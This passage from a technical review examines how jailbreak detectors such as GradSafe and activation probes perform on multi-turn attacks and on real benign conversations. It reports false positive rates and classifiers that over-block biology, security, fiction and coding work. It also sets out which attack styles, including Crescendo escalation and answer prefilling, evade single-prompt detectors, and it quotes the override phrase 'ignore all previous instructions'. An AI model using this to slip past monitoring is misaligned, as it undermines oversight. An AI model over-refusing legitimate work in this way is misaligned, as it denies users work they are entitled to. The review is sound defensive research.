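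Related detectors have worked on single prompts with Qwen models. Yang and colleagues ran GradCoo, which discards the sign of the gradient, on the same Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its F1 on XSTest was 11.5 points higher than when they asked the model itself whether each prompt was safe. The gain was small on Qwen2.5 models with three billion parameters or fewer. Chiniya and colleagues tested Gradient-Controlled Decoding, which adds a second reply, on three sizes of the newer Qwen3. Its F1 was 83% to 89% on XSTest and 71% to 74% on ToxicChat, not far below the 92% and 83% they report for Llama 2 in the same comparison.

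Gradients in Qwen models therefore carry information about unsafe prompts, but neither detector is the basic GradSafe that Sheta and colleagues used. If the useful information lies in which parameters react rather than in the direction of the reaction, GradCoo could succeed where GradSafe's cosine similarity fails, even on a single prompt.

Moving GradSafe to another model can weaken it, even on single prompts. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested it on twelve kinds of single-prompt jailbreak. Its mean ROC-AUC was 0.94 on Llama 2 and 0.95 on Llama 3, but 0.79 on Mistral and 0.81 on Vicuna. With a threshold chosen to target a 5% FPR on real users' prompts, it caught 65% of attacks on Llama 3 and 35% on Mistral.

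The details of the adaptation may matter as much as the model. With largely the same kinds of attack, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found only 0.63 on Llama 3 and 0.38 on Vicuna. Differences in the benign prompts probably explain part of the gap. Implementation may explain some of the rest, because Tehabsim and colleagues wrapped each prompt in the model's chat format and describe their versions for models other than Llama 2 as their own adaptations. The two teams got 0.95 and 0.63 from the same method on Llama 3 with single prompts, so the value of 0.56 on Qwen conversations cannot be attributed to the conversations alone. Running the Qwen reference direction on XSTest would help considerably in separating the effect of the conversations from that of the adaptation to Qwen.

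## False positives on long benign conversations

GradSafe's results on MHJ and Crescendo all depend on the 2,000 WildChat conversations used as benign data. In an earlier test, Sheta and colleagues used 183 benign conversations they had generated with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the detector distinguished the 537 MHJ attacks from those almost perfectly.

### Synthetic and real conversations

For both three-message windows and full-history scoring on Llama 3.1, Sheta and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on the synthetic set and applied it unchanged to WildChat. The last column of the table uses the threshold from the synthetic set in every row.

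| Text scored | Benign data | ROC-AUC | Average precision | Benign conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 messages | Synthetic | 0.984 | 0.995 | 16 of 183 (8.7%) |
| 3 messages | WildChat | 0.761 | 0.428 | 1,817 of 2,000 (90.9%) |
| Full history | Synthetic | 0.978 | 0.993 | 28 of 183 (15.3%) |
| Full history | WildChat | 0.738 | 0.404 | 1,813 of 2,000 (90.7%) |

With three-message windows, the best F1 on the synthetic set was 0.974, which implies that the detector caught 525 of the 537 attacks. An attack's score does not depend on the benign data, so with WildChat as the benign set, the detector flagged the same 525 attacks at that threshold. It also flagged 1,817 benign conversations. As a result, 22% of its flags were correct, compared with 21% if it had flagged every conversation.

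The two benign sets differ in length and content as well as realism. The Gemini conversations are mostly two turns long, while the WildChat sample matches the longer attacks in length. The Gemini conversations are polished exchanges about cooking, travel, hobbies, general knowledge and short writing tasks. WildChat also includes role-play, technical instructions and sensitive subjects. Attacks make up 75% of the synthetic test and 21% of the WildChat test.

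The difference in length probably raised the synthetic ROC-AUC for three-message windows, because max pooling tends to give higher scores to conversations with more messages. If every message got a random score, attacks with MHJ's mix of lengths would outrank two-message conversations about 69% of the time. Full-history scoring doesn't use max pooling, but it still reached 0.978.

Conversation length cannot explain the threshold's failure either. With three-message windows, the detector left 183 WildChat conversations unflagged, so it flagged at least 557 of the 740 that had two or three user messages (75%). It flagged 8.7% of synthetic conversations of similar length. Most of the difference must come from what people wrote and how they wrote it.

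Sensitive subjects alone probably do not explain the 91% rate, because most WildChat conversations are not about anything sensitive. The synthetic threshold that Sheta and colleagues later carried over to Qwen was a similarity of only 0.0205, whereas GradSafe's original threshold on Llama 2 was 0.25. Ordinary messy text may score slightly higher than Gemini's tidy prose, and a slight rise is enough to trigger a flag when the threshold is this low.

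Benign data can distort the results of other detectors too. Mishra and colleagues found an extreme case in CoSafe, a set of 1,800 sessions. Every attack has three user turns and every benign session has one, so a detector that only counts turns gets a ROC-AUC of 1. They then built a set of 750 human-written attacks and 222 real benign conversations, all with three user turns. On this set, the ROC-AUC of the small version of Llama Guard 3 was 0.695, compared with about 1.0 on their synthetic data, but Qwen3Guard still reached 0.997.

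The kind of benign conversation that causes the most false positives varies by detector. In *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026) built a multi-turn benchmark from two sources and tested a list of dangerous words and phrases on it. At one threshold, the list flagged 84.4% of benign conversations from the first source, which share much of their vocabulary with the matching attacks, and 24.8% from the second. A detector trained on data from both sources showed the opposite pattern, flagging 1 of 77 benign conversations from the first source and 9 of 105 from the second.

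An average false positive rate over several benign sets depends on which sets the researchers include. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports an average below 1.5% for a detector that follows a prompt's representation through a model's layers. The average covers seven collections, mainly of short tasks, and none is a sample of long real conversations. The detector flagged none of the school mathematics problems or programming tasks, but it flagged between 2.9% and 6.1% of the general instructions in the Alpaca collection, depending on the model.

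### How the threshold rule favoured a low cut-off

Maximising F1 on the synthetic set pushed the threshold down, because that set contains almost three attacks for every benign conversation. F1 depends on the numbers of correct and incorrect flags, not on rates:

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (all flags + all attacks)

One percentage point of TPR is about 5.4 attacks in either test. One point of FPR is 1.8 conversations in the synthetic set but 20 in the WildChat set. Near each set's best threshold, catching one more point of attacks raises F1 as long as the FPR rises by less than 3.1 points on the synthetic set, or about 0.75 points on WildChat. A detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.85 on the synthetic set and 0.35 on WildChat.

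A threshold rule that gave more weight to false positives would have blocked fewer legitimate users but also detected fewer attacks. With three-message windows, the synthetic threshold catches 98% of MHJ attacks. Raising it until only 10% of WildChat conversations are flagged lowers that to 40%. The choice of threshold sets the balance between missed attacks and false alarms, but the overlap between attack and benign scores limits how far any threshold can reduce both.

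Retraining can reduce the overlap itself. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) describes a guardrail for single prompts in which a fast classifier passes uncertain cases to a larger model. The rule for passing them on includes an extra penalty for false positives, but the largest improvement came from training the larger model on questions like those in the test. This training reduced the number of legitimate legal questions it flagged from 85 of 238 to one.

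The mix of attacks and benign inputs also distorts the comparison of average precision, which fell from 0.995 on the synthetic set to 0.428 on WildChat. A random ranking would get about 0.75 on the first and 0.21 on the second. Precision at the synthetic threshold fell from 97% to 22%. If the synthetic set had contained 2,000 benign conversations, with the same FPR of 8.7%, its precision would have been 75%. The different mix therefore accounts for 22 points of the drop, and the higher scores of real conversations account for the other 53.

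Thresholds also transfer poorly between models. When Sheta and colleagues applied the Llama threshold of 0.0205 to Qwen2.5, the detector flagged 83% of WildChat conversations with one-message windows, 69% with three-message windows and 39% with full-history scoring. These rates are lower than Llama's because Qwen's scores fall in a different range. The detector did not work better on Qwen, where its ranking was close to random.

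### Attacks labelled as benign

Sheta and colleagues do not report how many of their WildChat conversations contained jailbreak templates or similar text. If some of these conversations are real attacks, a flag on one of them is correct, although the test counts it as a false positive. If a share c of the benign set consists of attacks, and the detector catches them at its usual rate, then

measured FPR = (1 − c) × true FPR + c × TPR

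Suppose 5% of the benign set is mislabelled, the true FPR is 10%, and the TPR is 51%, as it is for one-message windows. The measured FPR would then be 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 51% ≈ 12%. With the same mislabelling rate and TPR, a measured FPR of 10% would mean a true FPR of about 7.8%.

An error of this size does not change the main result. If 5% of the sample were attacks and the detector had flagged all of them, its true FPR at the synthetic threshold would be 90.4% instead of 90.9%. ROC-AUC for three-message windows would rise from 0.76 to about 0.78. Label errors alone would explain the drop from 0.98 to 0.76 only if about 46% of the WildChat sample were attacks.

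Attacks mislabelled as benign matter far more at the low false positive rates (FPRs) that a public service needs. If 5% of the benign set were actually attacks, a perfect detector would have a measured FPR of 5%, so the set could not show whether a detector meets a target of 0.1%. The share of mislabelled conversations also depends on what the detector is meant to catch. A conversation with pasted jailbreak text and a request for sexual fiction is an attack under a broad policy, but not for a classifier that screens only for help with weapons.

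Sheta and colleagues kept the suspicious conversations because they are part of real traffic and cause false positives. Removing them could discard legitimate conversations that resemble attacks, which would make the benign set too easy. For example, a novelist might paste a jailbreak template into a chat to ask how a character would have written it. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a small safety classifier, reports that phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions" triggered a flag even when the rest of the request was harmless. Removing every conversation that contains such a phrase would hide these false positives.

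The argument for removing suspicious conversations from the benign set is that attacks mislabelled as benign penalise good detectors. If two detectors flag the same number of truly benign conversations, the one that catches more of the mislabelled attacks has the higher measured FPR. A tester can avoid both problems by labelling the suspicious conversations individually and reporting the FPR with and without the confirmed attacks.

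The choice of labeller matters because automatic filters disagree. Subramanian and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma on 8,057 conversations from a collection of multi-turn attacks. The classifiers flagged 926 and 1,029 conversations respectively, but only 255 were flagged by both. A WildChat sample cleaned with one classifier could therefore differ considerably from a sample cleaned with the other. Two human annotators agreed more often, giving the same verdict on 91% of the 182 conversations they reviewed from the benchmark's unsafe test set.

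Reviewers checking labels should not know which conversations the detector flagged. In *GLiGuard*, a manual check of the classifier's errors suggested that many apparent false positives came from ambiguous or wrong labels, and that the true FPR was lower than measured. That is plausible, but a check limited to flagged inputs can only lower the FPR, because it misses attacks mislabelled as benign that the classifier failed to flag. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 real conversations with a mental health chatbot, avoided this problem in one of its checks by having clinicians review 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the automatic verdicts.

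### Messages, conversations, users and days

The same detector can have very different false positive rates depending on whether its developer counts messages, conversations or users. Suppose 1,000 legitimate users each have two conversations of five messages in a day, and the detector wrongly flags 100 messages, which belong to 60 conversations by 40 people. The false positive rate is 1% by message, 3% by conversation and 4% by user.

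| Unit | Flagged | Total | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Conversation | 60 | 2,000 | 3% |
| User, over one day | 40 | 1,000 | 4% |

If the same 1,000 people return every day for a month, the share who have had at least one false alarm would be 4% if the detector wrongly flags the same 40 people each day, and 71% if it wrongly flags a new random 4% each day. The rate per message is the same in both cases. A service that suspends accounts after a flag needs the rate per user, while a service that sends flags to human reviewers needs the number of false alarms per day.

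Subramanian and colleagues tested their model on 587 benign conversations written to resemble unsafe ones. The model scores each user message for whether it contributed to an unsafe outcome. It wrongly marked 731 of 3,683 messages (19.8%), and these were spread across 248 conversations (42.2%). If errors had been independent across messages, about 75% of conversations would have contained at least one, but they clustered, with about three in each affected conversation. A separate part of the model, which judges each conversation as a whole, wrongly flagged 20.4% of the conversations.

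An overall false-positive rate per conversation can also hide differences between short and long conversations. Sheta and colleagues recommend thresholds that take length into account, but they do not report false positives in their WildChat sample separately for short and long conversations. Suppose a detector using one-message windows flags 10% of the sample, its errors are independent across messages, and the short, medium and long conversations average 2.5, 5 and 10 messages. It would flag about 5% of the short conversations, 9% of the medium ones and 18% of the long ones. Correlation between messages would narrow the gap.

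Companies also publish their figures in different units. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The underlying classifiers run on every request, so the rate per request is probably lower, unless the affected sessions are unusually long. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues report for production traffic, because the two systems cover different subjects. Fable 5's safeguards also pass a flagged request to a less capable model instead of simply refusing it. Both figures include correct flags as well as false positives.

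A false positive rate can have the wrong denominator even when everything is counted in the same unit. Chiniya and colleagues divided GradSafe's false positives on XSTest by the number of all prompts instead of the number of safe prompts.

### How many flags would be correct

In the test on MHJ and WildChat, one-message windows caught 273 attacks and flagged 200 benign conversations, so 58% of the flags were correct. That percentage would be much lower in a real service, where attacks are much rarer.

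Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, and that the detector has the same TPR of 51% and FPR of 10%. Out of a million conversations, 1,000 are attacks, and the detector catches 510 of them. It also flags 10% of the 999,000 benign conversations, which is 99,900. The share of correct flags is

510 / (510 + 99,900) = 0.5%

So about 199 of every 200 flags would fall on a legitimate user. Even if the detector caught all 1,000 attacks, only 1% of its flags would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct at a TPR of 51%, the FPR would have to be about 0.05%. Sheta and colleagues do not report what share of attacks GradSafe catches at that FPR, but it must be below 51%, and is probably far below.

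The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the assumed attack rate. It would be 4.9% if one conversation in 100 were an attack, and 21% if one in 20 were, which is the contamination rate used in the earlier example. Some WildChat users wanted to test the chatbot's limits, so WildChat's attack rate may be higher than that of a tutoring service or an office assistant.

Corll's phrase-matching detector had a much lower false positive rate of 1.2%, wrongly flagging 121 of 10,000 WildChat conversations. Corll considers this low enough for production use. But if one in 1,000 conversations contained an attack, only about 7% of the detector's flags would be correct, even if it caught 91% of attacks, as it did on Corll's own attack set.

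Whether a low share of correct flags is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. Anthropic describes a two-stage system in which a classifier that uses little compute checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. More false positives are acceptable at the first stage because users do not notice them. In the example of a million conversations, GradSafe would pass on about 100,000. Suppose the second classifier caught 90% of the attacks among them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. The system would stop 459 attacks and 999 benign conversations, so 31% of its final flags would be correct. It would still miss 541 of the 1,000 attacks, most of them at the first stage.

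This calculation assumes that the second classifier is no more likely to make mistakes on conversations that GradSafe has flagged than on others. If both detectors react to the same alarming words, the second will remove fewer of GradSafe's false positives than calculated.

### Conversations that need their own rate

A detector with a low average trigger rate can still block nearly everything on one subject. Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions overall, but Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Someone who mainly asked about symptoms or laboratory results would have triggered the safeguards far more often than the average user. In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the classifier, which reduced biology-related fallbacks to a less capable model by about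 85% in its testing, and it expected these users to see far fewer of them.

*MultiTurnPSB* (2026) studies multi-turn attacks on medical chatbots, but it measures false positives on single prompts. It compares two classifiers based on general-purpose models, using 100 benign prompts from XSTest that were deliberately written to sound alarming. One classifier wrongly flagged 16% of them and the other 45%. These rates are weak evidence of how often either classifier would interrupt a patient who describes symptoms over ten messages.

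Fiction and role-play use many of the same devices as jailbreaks. All 121 of Corll's false positives came from WildChat, and they included requests to stay in character, creative writing with authority figures, and ordinary discussions of what AI can do. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 language models as safety judges of conversations between people and AI companions. The models flagged between 3% and 90% of the harmless conversations. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 23%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 flagged 26%. Companion services would need a far lower rate than these to block conversations automatically.

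People in distress may trigger a detector with intensely emotional messages that don't ask for anything harmful. A false alarm also takes time from the people meant to help. In *Beyond Simulations*, a language model judged each session four times, and clinicians at first reviewed every session it flagged at least once. This produced more false positives than they could handle, so the researchers raised the requirement to three flags out of four. A stricter rule can also miss more people who need help, so a separate FPR for distress is useful only alongside a separate TPR.

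Security specialists legitimately ask how attacks work. When OpenAI introduced automated monitoring for suspicious cyber activity, it warned that the monitoring might affect developers and security professionals while the company calibrated its classifiers. In September 2026, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reported that some users of Anthropic's models could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session after an update. A reduction in interventions shows that the previous settings were stricter, but not how many of the interventions were mistaken.

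Long coding sessions contain technical vocabulary and give a detector many chances to raise a false alarm. Other types of detectors have this problem as well as gradient-based ones. Two of the Gemini probes described earlier flagged large shares of long benign prompts that were mostly code. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a developer's guide to OpenAI's coding tool, describes dozens of user reports of legitimate work that triggered its cyber classifier. According to Vaughan, repeated flags could lead OpenAI to reroute all of an account's requests to a less capable model. Under such a rule, the false positive rate per user over several weeks matters more than the rate per message. That rate can't be calculated from user reports, because they leave out people who had no trouble.

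Length alone does not always make a system more cautious. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tested four models on 30 harmless scenarios with 20 prompts each, and recorded refusals at every turn. Three of the models refused outright about as often as in a comparison test with context, or slightly less often. But the models received at most four of their earlier replies at each turn, so the test did not give them a long history. It also measured the models' own refusals, which may not match a separate detector's flags.

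A detector's overall FPR depends on the mix of conversations on a service, because some kinds of benign conversation are flagged more often than others. The whole-conversation detector that Subramanian and colleagues trained flagged 5.5% of ordinary benign conversations and 20.4% of those written to resemble unsafe ones. If one in ten benign conversations on a general assistant resembled unsafe ones, its FPR there would be 7.0%. On a service for crime writers or security teams, where the share might be six in ten, its FPR at the same threshold would be 14.4%.

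## Evidence from models' hidden states

GradSafe may fail on Crescendo because nothing inside the model distinguishes these attacks from ordinary conversations, or because GradSafe doesn't detect a difference that is there. Studies of hidden states help decide between these explanations.

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a list of numbers, called the token's hidden state (4,096 numbers in Llama 3 8B). Activation probes use hidden states to estimate whether text is harmful. Researchers have applied probes to the same models as GradSafe, and a probe trained on short prompts faces the same shift when it is used on long conversations. Probes also have similar trouble with benign inputs. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a threshold set on one dataset did not transfer to another, and that probes flagged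 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful.

The evidence from probes is indirect because they use no gradient, only what the model computed while processing the text.

### Harmfulness directions in multi-turn attacks

Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, studied Google's Gemma 2 9B and the two models from the GradSafe tests on conversations, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They generated attacks with Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming, using GPT-4o as the attacker. They allowed 20 attempts per goal and up to ten turns per attempt.

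Husieva and Alvarez built their probe by averaging the hidden states of harmful examples and subtracting the average for benign ones. They scored each new input by how far its hidden states lay along the resulting direction. The examples came from JailbreakBench, which pairs each of 100 harmful goals with a benign goal on the same topic, so the subtraction should cancel most of the topic. They learned one direction from the goals presented as single prompts, another from the final turns of conversations that pursued the same goals, and a third, as a control, from the plain goals preceded by harmless filler turns.

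They also gave the model four different views of each conversation.

| Arrangement | What the model received |
|---|---|
| Full context | The conversation up to the current turn, with replies and turn markers |
| No context | The current user message alone |
| Neutral context | The plain goal after harmless filler turns |
| Compressed context | The whole conversation joined into one user message |

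Husieva and Alvarez found that the direction learned from conversations had the highest ROC-AUC overall. The single-prompt direction varied more between layers and was less reliable in the early ones. This suggests that a single-prompt direction loses some accuracy on conversations, but it doesn't establish that the direction fails. The size of the loss is also unclear, because they plot the ROC-AUC values as bar charts and describe only their order in the text.

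Harmful and benign conversations became easier to separate as they went on, especially with Crescendo and ActorAttack. Husieva and Alvarez suggest that later messages may state the harmful intent more explicitly. The labels also make early turns hard to classify, because a conversation with a harmful goal counts as harmful from its first message, even if that message is an innocent question.

Full context gave the best separation. Removing the history or joining the conversation into one message generally lowered ROC-AUC. If the current message alone determined the hidden state, removing the history should have made little difference. However, if Husieva and Alvarez applied a direction learned from full conversations to the other formats, part of the drop would come from the change of format.

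Husieva and Alvarez conclude that multi-turn attacks work even though the model's hidden states still encode the harm. Their test set makes this conclusion less certain. It has 50 harmful goals, chosen partly because a moderation service rated them very harmful, and 50 benign ones, such as getting rust off an old bike and finding the Hollywood Walk of Fame. Unlike the training goals, the test goals are not paired by topic, so a direction that partly tracks sensitive subjects could also separate them. GradSafe itself reached a ROC-AUC of 0.98 on MHJ when the benign conversations were about cooking and travel.

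### Different attacks, different directions

The directions learned from the three attack methods had low to moderate cosine similarity with one another. Each generally worked best on the method it came from, and transfer involving X-Teaming was weakest. A detector that stores one direction, like GradSafe, may therefore work on some attack methods and miss others.

Low cosine similarity between safety directions would not by itself prove that a probe fails to transfer. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that further training rotated a model's safety direction by up to 35 degrees (a cosine similarity of 0.82), yet a probe trained on the original model kept about the same accuracy. Husieva and Alvarez measured transfer directly, which is stronger evidence than the angle between the directions.

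The differences may also depend on where the researchers read the hidden state. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) followed the user's message with a short instruction to classify the input, and applied their probe at the end of that instruction. On Gemma 4 12B, this raised the ROC-AUC on a data source left out of training from 0.74 to 0.93 and made the malicious directions from different sources more alike. Those directions were already similar without the instruction on Llama 3.1 8B and a Qwen model. David and Fomin did not test multi-turn context, so their method may not bring the directions for Crescendo and X-Teaming closer together.

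*NeuroFilter* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) tracks how the hidden state changes over a conversation instead of scoring each turn separately. Its signal, "activation velocity", measures cumulative drift towards a violation. Das and Fioretto designed the method to protect private information held by AI assistants. For example, an assistant might be allowed to tell an insurance agent a client's policy details but not a diagnosis meant for the client's doctor. They also found that the directions for privacy violations depended on the context, so a direction learned in one setting may not suit another.

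### A probe trained on single exchanges

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) tested probes trained only on single exchanges. The models were Llama 3 8B and a version of it with "circuit breakers", extra training that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful content. The probes classified each token of a reply as harmful or benign, and were correct on more than 99% of test tokens from single exchanges.

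Bullwinkel and colleagues then took the final harmful reply from each of five Crescendo conversations and varied only how much of the conversation came before it. The probes tended to classify fewer of the reply's tokens as harmful as the history grew. In four of the five conversations, the share of tokens classified as harmful dropped sharply when they added one earlier exchange. It rose substantially when they replaced the whole conversation with a direct request for the same content.

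In this small study, the researchers carried out five attacks by hand on one model and its hardened version. They had no benign conversations for comparison. The probe's harm score might also drop for benign replies as the history grows, so the drop for attacks does not mean that they would rank below ordinary conversations.

The results seem to conflict with those of Husieva and Alvarez, who found that attacks became easier to separate as context accumulated. Both can be true if the probes use different directions. The table gives invented hidden states with only two numbers each.

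| Input | Hidden state | Score on single-prompt direction (1, 0) | Score on conversation direction (−0.1, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful single prompt | (1, 0) | 1.00 | −0.10 |
| Benign single prompt | (0, 0) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Final turn of an attack | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| Final turn of a benign conversation | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.20 | 0.06 |

Each direction is the harmful state minus the corresponding benign state. The single-prompt direction separates the two prompts perfectly but ranks the attack below the benign conversation. The conversation direction separates the conversations clearly but ranks the harmful prompt slightly below the benign one. If GradSafe's reference has the same weakness, GradSafe could miss a Crescendo attack even when the model contains a clear sign of it.

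### Why context helped the probes and hurt GradSafe

GradSafe became less accurate on Llama 3.1 when Sheta and colleagues joined more messages, but Husieva and Alvarez got their best results on the same model with the full conversation. The studies differ in several ways, and no experiment has tested these differences one at a time.

Husieva and Alvarez kept the assistant's replies and presented each message as a separate turn, while Sheta and colleagues left out the replies and joined the user messages into one text with horizontal lines between them. Compressing a conversation generally lowered ROC-AUC even when the replies were included, so the merged format may account for part of GradSafe's loss with wider windows. It cannot explain why GradSafe failed on Crescendo with one-message windows, because those involve no merging.

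When Bullwinkel and colleagues merged the conversation history into a single user prompt, the share of reply tokens classified as harmful hardly changed. They examined the tokens of the final reply, whereas Husieva and Alvarez used the last token of the user's message, which may explain why the results differ. One of the studies included only five attacks, so the effect of merging remains uncertain.

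Including the model's earlier replies might not help a detector calibrated on single prompts. When Bullwinkel and colleagues prevented the model from using its earlier replies, the probes classified more of the final reply as harmful in some of the attacks, so in those cases the earlier replies had made the final one look more benign to the probes. A gradient-based detector that included the replies would have more evidence, but comparing that evidence with a single-prompt reference might give the wrong result.

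The studies also differ in the data they used to derive the direction. In a pilot with only 20 attacks, Sheta and colleagues found that a reference built from multi-turn attacks did not improve GradSafe. Husieva and Alvarez made 20 attempts at each of 100 goals, which gives up to 2,000 attack conversations for each method and model. They also had a separate set for each attack method, whereas MHJ mixes several human tactics that may not share a direction.

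The attack and benign conversations in the two studies also differed in difficulty. Sheta and colleagues tested GradSafe on successful attacks and real WildChat traffic. Husieva and Alvarez describe their harmful conversations by goal, without restricting them to successful attacks. Failed attacks may be easier to detect because the model had already refused something in them. The hidden-state study also scored one chosen turn per conversation, which avoids the extra chances that max pooling gives long benign conversations to produce a high score.

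The effect of context also depends on what the added text contains. *LongGuard* (2026) measured the share of attention that six language models used as safety classifiers gave to an unsafe passage surrounded by harmless filler. As the input grew from about 250 to 32,000 tokens, that share dropped by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1. When the added text repeated the unsafe passage instead, the share was higher at 32,000 tokens than at 250, so the harmless filler caused the drop, not the length.

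The unsafe passage's share of the text shrank about 128-fold, but its share of attention shrank much less, so the classifiers still concentrated on it. Unlike filler, the earlier turns of a Crescendo attack lead towards the harmful request. Added context could therefore dilute one unsafe message in an unrelated conversation but still help to identify a gradual attack.

### Gemini probes on long and multi-turn inputs

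Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind report error rates for probes on long prompts and on conversations. Their probes use the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google deployed in Gemini.

The probes' training data included short prompts and synthetic multi-turn conversations but no long prompts. The thresholds were set on short prompts only. The tests covered all three kinds of input, with no prompts shared between training, threshold selection and testing. The long-prompt results therefore show how the probes perform on a kind of input missing from their training, while the multi-turn results show how they perform on new conversations after training on others.

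Kramár and colleagues made the long prompts by combining short requests with large amounts of code. The benign prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the attacks, the harmful request came before the code, after it, or just before the last block of code. These attacks resemble the simplified case of one unsafe message among many harmless ones.

The table gives the share of attacks missed and the share of benign inputs flagged. The "highest ten-token average" probe computes a weighted average of the token scores in each stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest. Kramár and colleagues chose it for further experiments.

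| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long benign inputs flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn benign inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Attention probe, weighted average of all tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
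| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
| Highest ten-token average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a classification prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

The attention probe can learn to give some tokens more weight, but it failed on long prompts almost as badly as the plain average. Taking the highest local average largely solved the problem. Adding long prompts to the attention probe's training data also largely solved it, but training then took 22 times as much compute.

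Neither solution worked as well on multi-turn attacks. The ten-token probe missed 26% of them, three times its miss rate on short attacks. The linear probe that used the highest running average missed only 5%, but it flagged three-quarters of the benign conversations. These attacks should have been easier to catch than Crescendo's, because they escalated until they were explicitly malicious. Harmful tokens getting lost in a long text are therefore only part of the problem in conversations.

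The test's design partly explains the high false positive rates on conversations. The benign conversations are about cybersecurity and build up gradually, as an attack would, without becoming malicious, so ordinary conversations would probably trigger fewer flags. Kramár and colleagues also chose their thresholds with a rule that weighted false positives on ordinary traffic 25 times as heavily as those on inputs resembling attacks.

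The test set of benign conversations also appears to be small, since all the false positive rates for these conversations match whole numbers out of 61. If the set has 61 conversations, the ten-token probe flagged seven of them, and the 95% interval for its false positive rate runs from about 6% to 22%. The thresholds came from short prompts, so the error rates don't measure how well the probes rank attacks above benign conversations. A threshold chosen on conversations might give a better balance between missed attacks and false positives.

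A detector trained on conversations may still miss attacks from other datasets. Subramanian and colleagues trained a detector on multi-turn data, and it caught 79% of the unsafe conversations in their own test set at a false positive rate of 5.5%. On MHJ, it caught only 16.8%, while Llama Guard caught 35.2% and ShieldGemma caught 28.9%. They did not measure false positives on benign conversations from outside their own data, so the gap between the detectors may partly reflect different thresholds.

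Long benign conversations can also cause false alarms in probes. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) warns that sustained technical discussion can produce hidden-state patterns that resemble malicious planning. Its probe checks for consistent evidence across parts of a text, which should reduce false alarms from isolated alarming words. However, a security engineer's long conversation may produce the same hidden-state patterns throughout without any harmful intent.

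### Whether gradients contain the same signal

Hidden states contribute to the gradients that GradSafe uses. For each token, the gradient formula given earlier multiplies a vector from the hidden state by one that depends on how much that position affects the loss on "Sure", then sums the results over all tokens. A probe can use the hidden state at one token directly, but GradSafe gets only this sum. If a token's hidden state contains a strong sign of harm but the token barely affects the probability of "Sure", little of that sign reaches the gradient.

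Husieva and Alvarez learned a direction in the model's hidden states that separated successful attacks from failed ones, and it was only weakly aligned with their harmfulness directions. They conclude that the model represents harmfulness and the decision to refuse partly separately. GradSafe relies on safety training having made the reply "Sure" unlikely, so it may miss a successful multi-turn attack that the model represents as harmful but is still inclined to answer. Husieva and Alvarez's evidence for this separation is correlational, and they did not compute the gradients of an agreeing reply.

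In tests on single prompts, a hidden-state detector caught attacks that GradSafe missed on the same models. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) copied hidden states from a model processing a harmful question, such as "How to make a bomb?", into the same model processing a harmless one, such as "How to make a cake?", and checked which copies caused a refusal. Across 40 pairs of prompts, the effect was strongest just after the harmful word, in the middle layers. It faded over later tokens and only partly recovered at the last one.

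The team built a detector called SALO that examines hidden states across many tokens and layers. They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a Mistral model, with thresholds that gave a 10% false positive rate on XSTest. SALO caught more than 85% of GCG attacks and 97% of AutoDAN attacks. The paper reports that GradSafe's detection rate fell to almost zero in some settings, such as attacks that write the start of the model's answer for it. SALO was trained on labelled safety data, which gave it an advantage. Even so, GradSafe may fail to detect a signal that is present in a model's hidden states.

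Together, these studies make it plausible that models' hidden states contain signs of multi-turn attacks that a single-prompt reference misses. The best evidence is that directions learned from conversations worked better than those learned from single prompts, though the benign data was easy to classify. None of the studies shows that gradients contain the same signal in a usable form, because none computed gradients on conversations that a probe had already separated into attacks and benign ones.

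## How to build a fair test

A fair test would change only whether each request reaches the detector in a single prompt or in a conversation with many turns. GradSafe's tests on conversations also used a different model, reference direction, attacks and benign data from its tests on single prompts, so the published results do not show how much accuracy a gradient-based detector loses because of the extra turns.

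### The same detector on single prompts

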